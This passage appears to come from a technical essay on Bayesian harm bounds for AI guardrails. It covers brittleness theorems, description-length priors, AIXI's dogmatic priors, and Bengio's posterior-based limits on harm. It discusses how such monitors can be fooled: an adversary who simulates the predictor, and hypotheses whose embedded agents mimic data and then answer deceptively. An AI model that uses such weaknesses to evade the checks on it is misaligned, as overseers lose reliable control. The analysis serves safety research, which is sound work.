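In the examples so far, the assessors held visibly different beliefs. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018; first circulated in 2013) proves that two assessors with almost identical models can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan call this extreme sensitivity "brittleness".

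In their simplest example, an assessor wants to know the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and makes a single, very precise measurement of 0.5. The model has one parameter, θ, with a uniform prior. Most of the probability lies near 0 when θ is close to 0, and near 1 when θ is close to 1. The model is symmetric, so the estimated mean is one half both before and after the measurement.

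A second model copies the first except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where it multiplies the density by a billionth for every θ below 0.999. If the gap is a millionth wide, then for any given θ, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most about a millionth. The second model's prior estimate of the mean is still about one half.

The two models give very different results after the measurement. Under the first model, if the measured value is 0.5, the chance that θ is at least 0.999 is about 1.2 in a million, because distributions with such a high θ rarely produce a value near the middle. The second model divides the likelihood of every θ below 0.999 by a billion. This makes the odds about 1,200 to 1 in favour of θ being at least 0.999 and raises the estimated mean to almost 1. A mirror-image model would bring the estimated mean close to 0.

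The general theorem covers every model within a chosen small total variation distance of the original. It mainly requires that the probability of an interval shrink to zero with the interval's width, uniformly over all positions and all distributions in the model. Owhadi and colleagues call this condition extremely weak, and most models of continuous measurements meet it. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimates from the nearby models span at least the whole range of values that the original prior gave any weight.

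A full-support prior makes the range of possible posterior estimates as wide as the model allows. If the hypotheses include systems that almost never cause harm and systems that almost always do, the range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. More observations do not narrow it, because the likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities of its observations. A hypothesis that gives even one observation a probability near zero therefore makes the entire record nearly impossible.

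In a related theorem, the assessor specifies only a distribution for the first k moments of the unknown distribution (the averages of X, X² and so on up to X^k) and considers every prior consistent with it. However large k is, the bounds on the posterior mean approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise. Owhadi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, which found stable answers for sets of priors that differ in only finitely many respects.

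Bayesian methods are also robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Conservative Bayesian inference benefits from this when it treats each trial as a success or a failure. Under its usual assumptions, the probability of the record depends only on the failure probability, so nobody can make the record nearly impossible without also changing the failure probability.

*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) calculates how precise the data must be. For a uniform distribution over the possible moments and one observation measured to within δ, the worst posterior mean is at least

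1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

where e is about 2.718. If the assessor constrains only the first moment, a precision of one part in a million guarantees a worst case above 0.9. With ten moments, the same guarantee requires a precision of about 2 × 10^−44, which no instrument could reach. The formula gives only a lower limit, however, so it does not show that estimates are stable at ordinary precision. The paper also notes that the instability does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods, since Bahadur and Savage, and later Donoho, found similar results for other statistical estimators.

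### Consistency without robustness

Brittleness does not contradict the convergence theorems, because consistency is about how estimates from one fixed prior behave as the record grows, while robustness is about how much they change when the prior varies and the record stays fixed. The two assessors who gave the unseen harm probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a million both have consistent estimates of its probability, but after a clean record of any length, those estimates still differ by a factor of 10,000.

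Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, argue that convergence to the truth conflicts with robustness to small changes in the prior. Moving a billionth of the prior weight can create convergence or destroy it. In a space too large to cover with finitely many small neighbourhoods, a full-support prior has to give some neighbourhoods less than a billionth of its weight. Moving that weight elsewhere can leave one of these neighbourhoods with none, and the posterior will then not converge to a truth inside it.

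One way to restore stability is to measure the distance between priors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given finite record, a small change in the prior by this measure has a small effect on the posterior. The two models in the one-observation example are infinitely far apart by this measure, because their priors give weight to different distributions. Owhadi and colleagues reply that one cannot test for this kind of closeness with discrete data, and that it could be too strong an assumption when certifying a safety-critical system.

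### Models that fit the data too well

The main objection is that someone has to see the data before choosing the perturbation. Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, illustrate this with four measurements: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. An ordinary model gives a posterior mean of 0.26 for a parameter whose true value is 0.30. Setting the density to zero around those four values for every parameter below 0.99 forces the posterior mean above 0.99. Under the original model with a parameter of 0.99, the probability that all four measurements would be 0.40 or less is about 10^−38.

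Wallstrom and Higdon argue that nobody would know where to put the gaps before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards. A calculation using the one-observation example supports them. Suppose the assessor thinks there may be a gap, but considers it equally likely to be at any of a million positions. Averaged over those positions, the gap lowers the likelihood of the observation by only about one part in a million, and the estimated mean returns to one half.

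Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior always depends on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so this objection would dismiss the whole approach. The least favourable prior in conservative Bayesian inference does depend on the record, but it consists of failure rates that an engineer might fear, whereas a gap at exactly the measured value doesn't correspond to any fault that anyone suspects. They defend taking the worst case over a set of priors, but they don't show that this set represents reasonable doubt.

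In *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, which covers the paper on Selberg formulas, University of Toronto statistician Michael Evans observes that if a set of priors includes some concentrated on the extreme values, the posterior range will trivially be as wide as possible. He sees no clear justification for including every prior that agrees on a few moments.

Their second reply does not need such extreme gaps. Suppose an assessor wants the probability that a measurement between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, and states only that the unknown distribution's mean is expected to be 3/8. Before any data, the highest possible estimate is one half. Now require every hypothesis to give the observed data a probability within a factor s of some reference value. As the measurements become more precise, the highest posterior estimate approaches

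1 / (1 + 1/s²)

If s is 1, the data have the same probability under every hypothesis, so the assessor learns nothing and the estimate stays at one half. The estimate rises to 0.8 when s is 2 and to 0.99 when s is 10. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because an assessor learns from differences in likelihood, and those same differences can let a bad prior produce a wrong estimate.

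Small errors can accumulate in the same way. If hypotheses may differ from the reference by a factor of t on each of n observations, s² becomes t^(2n). An error of 1 per cent per observation raises the highest estimate from 0.5 to 0.88 after 100 observations, and to almost 1 after 1,000. This worst case requires all the errors to favour the same conclusion. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but systematic errors would not. In the earlier traffic-light example, a hypothesis with the correct harm rate lost nearly all its weight because it was wrong by 0.3 percentage points about red lights. Constructing that error did not require looking at the data, so it is a more realistic danger than a gap.

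Critics also question the assumption of unlimited precision. Evans points out that all real measurements are bounded and have finite accuracy, so there are finitely many possible data values and continuous distributions are only approximations. He suggests asking whether a paradox survives when everything is finite. On a finite scale, a small enough change to the model does have a small effect on the posterior from a given record, but the change may have to be very small. If an instrument has 1,000 equally likely readings, altering the model by 0.001 can rule one of them out, and few assessors could vouch for a model more accurately than that.

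Statisticians disagree about how much the results matter. A few months after Wallstrom and Higdon's paper, Wasserman (2013) wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* that in his opinion neither the challenge nor Freedman's 1965 theorem had been answered. The objections weaken the claim that any posterior can be made to give any answer in practice. They do not affect the 10,000-fold disagreement about an unseen harm, which involves no gaps and requires no precise measurements.

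### Conditioning on an approximate match

If exact data cause the problem, an assessor can condition on less exact data. In the one-observation example, suppose the assessor conditions only on the measurement falling between 0.49 and 0.51. A gap one millionth wide lowers the probability of that event by about one part in 20,000, so both models give an estimated mean of about one half.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, develop this idea for models that are slightly wrong. They imagine ideal data that follow the model exactly and treat the observed data as a corrupted version. Instead of assuming that the two are identical, they condition on the distance between their distributions being below some limit. The limit can itself be uncertain. If distance means Kullback–Leibler divergence and the limit has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result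 is approximately an ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

1 / (1 + n/α)

A record of n observations then counts as n/(1 + n/α) observations, which never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson's example tests whether a coin is fair. Half the prior probability is on "fair" and half is spread uniformly over all other probabilities of heads. The experimenters want to tolerate errors of about two percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors produce 51 per cent heads. After a million tosses, the ordinary posterior probability of "fair" is about 10^−84, while their formula gives 96 per cent. If the record instead shows 56 per cent heads, well outside the tolerance, their formula gives 0.3 per cent.

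They prove that, in the limit of a long record, small changes in the distribution of the data have small effects on the coarsened posterior, provided that the chosen distance also changes little. A distance that compares only the broad shapes of distributions would protect against a gap with zero density. Raising the likelihood to a power would not, because zero remains zero at any positive power. Owhadi and colleagues similarly suggest that robust inference should perhaps use coarser models when information is limited.

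Coarsening is a serious drawback when estimating rare harms because it limits the effective number of observations. With a uniform prior on the harm rate and α = 1,250, the estimated probability of harm cannot fall below about 1 in 1,250, however many clean trials the system completes. Under the Dirichlet process with c = 1, the two estimates for an unseen harm stop falling at about 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 1.25 billion, still a factor of 10,000 apart.

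To support an estimate of one in a million from a uniform prior, the assessor would need an α of about a million, which means trusting the model to describe an even chance to within about 0.07 percentage points. A fixed limit on the distance does not solve the problem either. As the record grows, the posterior falls to zero outside the limit and returns to the prior inside it. If harm occurs once in a million trials, a hypothesis of one in a billion is 0.000006 nats away. Allowing for an error of 0.2 percentage points in an even chance requires a limit larger than that distance, so the two harm rates keep their prior odds however long the record becomes.

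## Weighting hypotheses by description length

A computer program is a finite string of symbols, so an assessor can list all possible programs, treat each as a hypothesis about the data and give it a positive weight. This prior has full support on the space of programs, but the assessor still has to choose the weights. One long-standing proposal is to halve a program's weight for each extra bit in its length.

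### From lengths to probabilities

Suppose each program calculates the probability of the next observation from the observations before it. A description-length prior gives a program of L bits the weight

2^(−L)

The weights must have a finite total. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of each length would have a combined weight of one, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. A prefix-free code avoids this because no program in it is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Adding 01 would break the rule because it begins with 0, which is already a program.

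By the Kraft inequality, the weights in any prefix-free code add up to at most one. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the chance that a series of fair coin tosses starts with a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), which is the program's weight. Because the code is prefix-free, no series can start with two different programs, so these chances cannot add up to more than one. If they add up to less, the assessor can rescale them to total one.

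Short programs are scarce. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, since each takes up at least 2^(−k) of the total prior probability. Excluding a hypothesis is equivalent to giving it an infinite description length.

An assessor can also turn any prior into code lengths by setting L = −log2 P(H). In the earlier device example, the 90 per cent on "sound" and 10 per cent on "faulty" become 0.15 and 3.3 bits. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), a paper on finding equations that fit data, adds the length of a model to the length of the data when encoded using that model. The model with the smallest sum has the highest posterior probability. A program 10 bits longer than another must therefore make the data 1,024 times as probable to have the same posterior probability. Since choosing a code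 is the same as choosing a prior, a preference for short programs needs as much justification as any other prior.

### Bengio's case for unlimited length

Bengio and colleagues set no limit on the length of a theory, because any limit might exclude the correct one. The exponential penalty keeps the vast number of longer theories from outweighing the shorter ones. Bengio also assumes that the correct theory has a reasonable, finite length.

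He also argues that known human theories would have short descriptions, because a program could cite a scientific paper or encyclopedia entry instead of spelling the theory out. Picking one entry from 100 million takes 27 bits, whereas a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 24,000. A new theory that builds on existing concepts would have a shorter description than one that needs many new definitions. If the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, it should also predict any harm that a person could predict from a theory that fits the data.

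If the description language already contains an encyclopedia, programs can describe known hazards in fewer bits. This is an advantage over a prior without that knowledge, because much of what people know about hazards comes from accidents that nobody wants to repeat. But the descriptions are shorter only because the designer put human knowledge into the prior by choosing that language. The choice also favours familiar hazards over unfamiliar ones. If a program needs 100 more bits to describe a danger that nobody has written about, its weight falls by a factor of about 10^30.

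### Solomonoff's bound on total error

Ray Solomonoff, who introduced this way of weighting programs in the 1960s, proved that its predictions converge on the truth if some program describes it. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let M(x) be the probability of a record x averaged over all programs by their prior weights, and T(x) its probability under the true program, which has length L. The true program contributes 2^(−L) × T(x) to the average, and no other contribution is negative, so

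M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × T(x)

Taking logarithms gives

ln[T(x)/M(x)] ≤ L × ln 2

The left side adds up, over the observations in the record, how much the true program's log-probability exceeds the average's. Its expected value is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictions from the truth. This total never exceeds L × ln 2, or 0.693 nats per bit of the true program, however long the record grows.

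*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit of L wrong predictions when the data are a deterministic sequence of 0s and 1s. Each time the more heavily weighted prediction is wrong, the programs that made it are eliminated, and they hold at least half the remaining weight. More than L mistakes would leave a total weight below 2^(−L), which is impossible because the true program is never eliminated and has a weight of 2^(−L) by itself.

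These guarantees are stronger than those from the convergence theorems for non-parametric priors, but they still allow a catastrophe. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long, so the total error is at most 693 nats. If an action is certain to cause harm and the average gives that harm a probability of one in a million, the mistake adds only 13.8 nats to the total error, so the bound would allow fifty such mistakes.

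The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur. The predictions can be almost perfect for years and then fail the first time a new kind of action comes up. For a short record, the bound may guarantee nothing. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest correct program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee that even one of the first m predictions is right. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, far too few to describe how a vehicle or an AI model behaves.

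Underestimating a rare harm uses up the allowance very slowly. Assigning a probability of one in a billion to a harm whose true probability is one in a million uses about 0.000006 nats per trial, so 693 nats would permit that error for about 117 million trials, during which about 117 harms would occur.

### What an exception costs

Suppose an AI agent has caused no harm so far. Under one theory, "always safe", it never will. Under another, "safe until a certain action is first tried", it will cause harm if it ever takes that action. Both theories fit the record perfectly, so until the agent tries the action, their odds depend only on how many more bits it takes to write the exception.

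Suppose the language has a built-in term for the action, and the exception adds 10 bits. The odds of the dangerous theory are then 1 to 1,024. In another language, a program has to define the action from simpler operations, and the exception adds 30 bits, so the odds are 1 to about 1.07 billion. A guardrail that blocks every action with an estimated probability of harm above 1 in 100,000 will block this one under the first language and allow it under the second, even though both priors have full support and the record is the same.

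The average over programs at least gives the dangerous theory some weight. The minimum description length rule, which selects the shortest theory consistent with the data, would drop it in either language.

In some languages, the exception adds no length to the description. Philosophers know the problem from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that description length does not settle which pattern to expect next. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, because the second needs a counter. A language with different basic operations can reverse the order. Someone could likewise design a language in which "safe until first tried"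 is a single word and "always safe" needs a longer definition.

Even in an ordinary programming language, a hypothesis's weight can depend on how briefly it can be written rather than on the hazard it describes. A program for "safe for n trials and harmful afterwards" has to specify n. Most numbers around a million take at least about 20 bits to specify, but 1,000,000 has the short description 10^6. The estimated chance of harm on the next trial could therefore be higher after exactly a million clean trials than after 1,372,915, for no reason connected with the system. Neth points out that predictions also depend on how someone encodes the real situation as a string of bits.

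### The invariance theorem

Supporters of Solomonoff's approach reply that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant. A universal language can express every computable procedure, including an interpreter for any other language. If an interpreter for language A takes c bits in language B, then any program in A also runs in B with those c bits in front of it. The shortest description of anything is therefore at most c bits longer in B than in A. This result, called the invariance theorem, also holds in the other direction, with a different constant.

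The constants do not grow with the record, so enough informative data will outweigh them. Neth also cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which implies that, with probability one, the predictions from any two such priors eventually agree.

But the constants can be large compared with the evidence available. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the odds between two theories can differ between the two languages by a factor of up to 2^2000, or about 10^602. Suppose the probability of a harm in each trial is one in a million under one theory and one in a billion under the other. If the higher rate is the true one, a million trials provide about 8.5 bits of evidence on average, and 2,000 bits would take about 235 million trials.

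This is a worst case, and two sensibly designed languages would usually disagree by much less. But the gap between 10 and 30 bits in the guardrail example reverses the decision, even though it is far smaller than the theorem allows.

Several researchers have looked for a way to choose the language. Markus Müller proposed weighting each universal language by how easily the others can simulate it, but found that no stable set of weights exists for all universal languages. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) use a similar method and obtain unique weights once the assessor has picked a set of languages to compare. They acknowledge that the choice of that set is still subjective.

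A description-length prior can help despite this, as their experiments show. They fitted 12 data points with polynomials of up to the twentieth degree. Standard training overfitted the points, even with 1,000 extra points for deciding when to stop. Their method found much simpler curves, and its uncertainty estimates grew outside the range of the data, as they should.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question, and they say it remains open whether the Bayesian framework is neutral enough about the choice of theories. The choice of language also affects the harm bounds they hope to derive from the posterior, since it sets the true theory's weight.

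### Universal priors that make an agent behave badly

Leike and Hutter call a prior universal if it gives positive weight to every environment in a very broad class that includes all the computable ones. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such a prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. A poor choice of description language causes an ordinary predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

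To build a "dogmatic prior", a designer picks any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a small number ε. The designer then adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward, the minimum on a scale from 0 to 1, forever after the first departure from it. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and an ordinary universal prior gets ε/2. As long as the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so the agent's belief in the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε).

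With ε = 0.01, that share is 99 per cent. The agent expects to earn at most 0.0099 by departing from its policy. If the policy earns 0.02, the agent will stick to it even if another action would earn 1, so it never makes the observation that would correct its belief.

Short interpreters between the two languages do not rule out a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, any program in the ordinary language needs only seven extra bits to run in the language behind the dogmatic prior. An interpreter in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple. The construction works because a prior can put 99.9 per cent of its weight on a single computable environment, spread the other 0.1 per cent in the usual way, and still be universal. That environment could equally be one in which an untried, dangerous action is harmless.

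Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. They design a language in which every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, the observations in those steps do not depend on what the agent does. A guardrail with this prior would give every proposed sequence of actions the same probability of harm. Leike and Hutter regard the language as unnatural, partly because it contains no program of m bits or fewer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

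Scientist AI would not choose actions to maximise a reward, so it could not become trapped in a policy as AIXI does. However, it would have to judge actions that an agent proposes and nobody has taken. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly but generally does not learn what other behaviour would have led to. A guardrail has the same gap if its data covers only permitted actions.

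More exploration would fill the gap. Leike and Hutter's BayesExp agent explores enough to overcome its prior in the long run, whatever description language defines that prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. With a long enough planning horizon, Bayesian agents do better in environments where every state remains reachable, because no mistake is permanent, but an environment where an irreversible catastrophe can happen doesn't meet that condition.

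### Neth's dilemma

No algorithm can calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly. To find the shortest program that produces some data, an algorithm would need to know whether each shorter program still running will ever produce that data, and no general method can determine this. A practical system might stop searching after a fixed time and use the shortest program it has found.

Neth argues that this solution undermines the reply to the language problem. Different Solomonoff priors eventually agree because they give zero probability to the same events, but computable approximations may give zero probability to different events. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. One such sequence starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if the prior, given the bits so far, assigns 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The prior gives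 each bit after the first at most an even chance, so its probability for the whole sequence is zero, although a simple procedure generates every bit.

The sequence that Putnam's method produces depends on the prior. If an assessor gives each trial an even chance of failure regardless of the record, the method produces an endless run of successes, a pattern that many other priors would learn quickly. Two approximations can therefore rule out different sequences, and a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that they may then move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. A designer could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that is the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff's approach was meant to avoid.

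One objection is that the uncomputable prior could express the system's real beliefs, and the approximation could be only a tool for calculation. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior.

The sequences Putnam constructed act like an opponent who can run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it expects. That possibility is worth considering when a guardrail monitors a capable agent, even though the sequences may look contrived. Neth also observes that eventual agreement does not help with predictions from a short record, even for the ideal prior, and this is a more pressing problem for most safety claims.

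### Agents inside the hypotheses

A short program can describe a simple world that, if it runs long enough, contains intelligent beings. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such beings might work out that someone is using data from their world to make predictions. They could reproduce the real data accurately until an important question came up, and then give the answer that served their own ends. Until then, their program would fit the data as well as a correct theory, so only its length would count against it.

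Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect hypotheses with hidden goals to have little weight. First, adding an agent with goals to a causal theory takes extra bits. Ten extra bits would reduce the theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more. Second, a neural network that approximates the posterior has limited computing power, so using some of it for a long-term plan would make its predictions worse elsewhere and lower the theory's likelihood. They add that the threat from hidden goals needs more research.

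The argument from length works against a hypothesis that adds an agenda to an honest theory, because the agenda takes extra bits. It is weaker against Christiano's version, in which the goals arise from the simple laws of an imagined world instead of being written into the program. An honest theory needs bits to specify the laws of the real world and the place of the record within it, so it is not obvious which program would be shorter.

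The argument from computing power applies to both versions, since simulating a whole world would take far more computation than any real system has. But this protection comes from the approximation, not the prior. Bengio and colleagues explain that limited computation favours theories that take little computation to use, as when chemists rely on approximations because the equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve for large molecules. A true theory of a hazard could therefore lose weight if its consequences took a lot of computation to work out.

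### Truths that no program describes

Programs that calculate probabilities can describe random processes, so the truth does not have to be deterministic. Nor does a program have to match it exactly. If a program of L bits has a divergence of d nats per trial from the truth, the same argument as before limits the total expected error over n independent trials to

L × ln 2 + n × d

Suppose a harm's true rate is close to one in a million but has infinitely many digits. A program that outputs the rate to within 1 per cent adds about 0.05 nats to the expected log loss over a billion trials, which is negligible.

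The term n × d becomes a problem when every available program has a systematic error. That could happen if the real process is uncomputable, but a more common cause is that a practical system can examine only a small fraction of all programs. The program that the posterior favours may then be badly wrong about harm, as in the earlier traffic-light example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against treating a high posterior probability as confirmation that a model is adequate. It recommends keeping separate evidence of a model's failures, for example by checking its predictions against the data and looking for anomalies.

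### Simplicity without short programs

A prior can favour simple hypotheses without measuring their description length. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an online essay, describes a prior with two levels. The assessor divides the probability evenly among a few general theories, then divides each theory's share among its specific versions. A flexible theory has more versions, so each version gets less probability.

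Suppose one theory gives a vehicle the same failure rate on all roads, with 100 possible values from 0 to 99 per cent. A more flexible theory has separate rates for dry and icy roads, which makes 10,000 combinations. If each theory gets half the prior, divided equally among its possibilities, a single rate of 3 per cent has a weight of 1 in 200, while the combination of 3 per cent on dry roads and 3 per cent on ice has a weight of 1 in 20,000. The two hypotheses make the same predictions, but the simpler one starts with 100 times the weight.

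This prior can give a much higher chance of failure in untested conditions than a description-length prior does. After a long clean record on dry roads only, the two theories are still equally probable, because they fit that record equally well. Under the flexible theory, all 100 icy rates are still equally likely, so the overall chance of failure on the first icy trip is about 25 per cent. Under a description-length prior with only two theories, "never fails" and "always fails on ice", that chance would be about 1 in 1,000 if the second takes 10 more bits to describe.

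The essay favors the two-level approach because it measures simplicity by what a theory claims about the world, such as how many kinds of thing exist and how uniform the laws are. The number of symbols in a program is easier to calculate but may have little to do with simplicity in this sense. The essay concedes that nobody has yet formalized the idea and that the choice of general theories can be unclear. For example, Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy could count as two theories or as two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. In the vehicle example, adding a third general theory with a separate rate for fog would cut the single-rate theory's share from a half to a third.

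Commenters on the essay replied that Solomonoff's prior also comes from treating possibilities equally. If all very long strings of bits are equally likely, a short program has more weight because more of those strings begin with it. They also suggested that in a language built around any set of basic concepts, theories that are simple in those terms would have short programs. If they are right, both approaches require the same choice of which concepts to treat as basic.

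Bayesian updating can also favour some hypotheses over others of the same length. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. After n observations, updating penalises such a model for complexity by about λ × ln n nats. In ordinary models λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be smaller if the predictions barely change when a parameter moves away from its best value. Suppose two models take the same number of bits to write and fit the data equally well, but one has λ = 1/2 and the other has λ = 1/3 because small errors in its parameter affect its predictions less. After a million observations, updating will have favoured the second model by a factor of about ten.

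## Turning the posterior into an upper bound on harm

An assessor who cannot justify a prior's exact weights may still trust them to separate plausible theories from far-fetched ones. A guardrail could then use the posterior only to decide which theories to take seriously, and block any action that is too likely to cause harm under at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues developed this idea in their work on Bayesian oracles, first circulated in 2024 and published in 2025.

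### Why the average is not enough

Suppose theories with 99 per cent of the posterior imply that an action is harmless, while a theory with the other 1 per cent implies that it will certainly cause harm. The average probability of harm is 1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the action. If the posterior weights are right, about one in a hundred such actions would cause harm, which is within the limit. But the true probability of harm from this particular action is either zero or one, so the average is not an upper bound on it.

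As in the earlier committee example, the highest estimate among the plausible theories bounds the true probability of harm if the true theory is one of them. The proofs by Bengio and colleagues are therefore about how to define "plausible" so that the true theory qualifies.

### Independent data

In the simplest case, the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The assessor finds the theory with the largest product

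posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point in the record onwards, this limit is at least the true probability of harm. By Doob's theorem, the true theory, T, eventually has a higher posterior than any other. If the rule still picks a different theory, C, then

P(C | D) × harm(C) ≥ P(T | D) × harm(T)

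Since C has the lower posterior, it must have the higher probability of harm.

The proof does not give the number of observations needed before the guarantee holds, and an assessor cannot tell from the record whether there have been enough. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1 per cent and gives an action a 50 per cent chance of harm, while a wrong theory has the other 99 per cent and gives the action a 1 per cent chance. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.005 for the true theory and 0.0099 for the wrong one, so the rule picks the wrong theory and sets the limit at 1 per cent. The guarantee starts only once the true theory has the highest posterior, and by then the extra caution is unnecessary because the assessor could get the exact answer from the most probable theory.

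The proof relies on Doob's theorem, so it also does not cover theories that the data cannot distinguish, such as the earlier pair about icy roads.

### A floor under the true theory's posterior

An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a different argument that covers every moment in the record, including the first.

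Let w be the current posterior of the true theory, T(z) the probability that this theory gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the average of that probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies w by T(z)/M(z), so it multiplies 1/w by M(z)/T(z). Since the observation follows the true theory, the expected value of the new reciprocal is

Σ T(z) × (1/w) × M(z)/T(z) = (1/w) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/w

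where the sums run over the observations that can occur. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale.

In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at W has at most a W/λ chance of ever reaching λ. If a share price were a supermartingale and the chance were higher, an investor could profit on average by buying at W and waiting to sell at λ, which the definition rules out. Here the supermartingale is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, so W is 1 divided by its prior. Setting λ to 1/(δ × prior) makes W/λ equal to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

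Suppose the device in the example is faulty, and the assessor gave this a prior of 10 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.5 per cent. The posterior drops below it only if the device completes 309 runs without a failure. A faulty device does this 4.5 per cent of the time, just within the 5 per cent allowed.

No higher floor is possible in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which two theories differ only in their predictions for the first observation. The true theory assigns probability δ to one outcome, and the other theory assigns it probability 1. If that outcome occurs and the true theory has a small prior, its posterior falls to about δ times that prior and stays there, because later observations can't distinguish the two theories.

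### From the floor to a harm bound

The floor leads directly to a first bound. The true theory's product of posterior and harm probability cannot exceed the largest product of any theory, and its posterior is at least δ times its prior. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ largest product / (δ × prior of the true theory)

For the faulty device after 100 clean runs, the largest product is 0.039 × 0.01. Dividing it by 0.005 gives a limit of about 8 per cent, while the true probability is 1 per cent. After a failure, the posterior of "faulty" rises to 1 and the limit becomes 200 per cent, which is useless.

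Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already defined a set of plausible theories that gives a tighter bound. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.1 and four theories have posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. The second theory stays because 0.30 is a third of 0.90. The third and fourth are dropped because 0.06 is about 6 per cent of 0.96 and 0.04 is 4 per cent of 1. The most probable theory always stays, however small its posterior, so the set is never empty.

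The combined posterior is at most 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the floor ensures that the true theory always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. With α = 0.004, the assessor of the faulty device would keep "faulty" in the set through 330 clean runs, and the upper limit would be 1 per cent. After the 331st clean run, the limit would drop to zero, but a faulty device has only a 3.6 per cent chance of completing 331 clean runs.

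### Choosing α without knowing the truth

The condition on α contains the prior weight of the true theory, which an assessor does not know without knowing which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of this weight, but concede that they "cannot offer general guidance" on estimating it, since it depends entirely on the prior.

Suppose the assessor uses a description-length prior and guesses that the true theory takes 100 bits to write. Its weight is then 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^−31, and for δ = 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10^−32. If the guess is slightly too low, the guarantee weakens quickly, because the chance that the true theory stays in the set is at least

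1 − α / (prior of the true theory)

The guarantee is 95 per cent for a true theory of 100 bits, 80 per cent for 102 bits and 20 per cent for 104 bits. For 105 bits, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Changing the description language can easily change a theory's length by more than five bits.

An unsure designer can choose a much smaller α, such as one suited to a true theory of 1,000 bits. The bound then holds for a far wider range of priors, but the set also admits more theories. Even an α of 4 × 10^−32 can admit more than 10^31 theories when one theory holds half the posterior.

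### Theories that forbid everything

Suppose one theory has nearly all the posterior probability, and all of an agent's actions are harmless under it. With α = 4 × 10^−32, the set also includes every theory that fits the record equally well and takes up to 104 more bits to write. In the previous section, the theory "safe until a certain action is first tried" took 10 extra bits in one language and 30 in another, and a guardrail that averaged over theories blocked the action only in the first language. A guardrail that acts on the worst theory in the set would block the action in both, so it depends less on the language.

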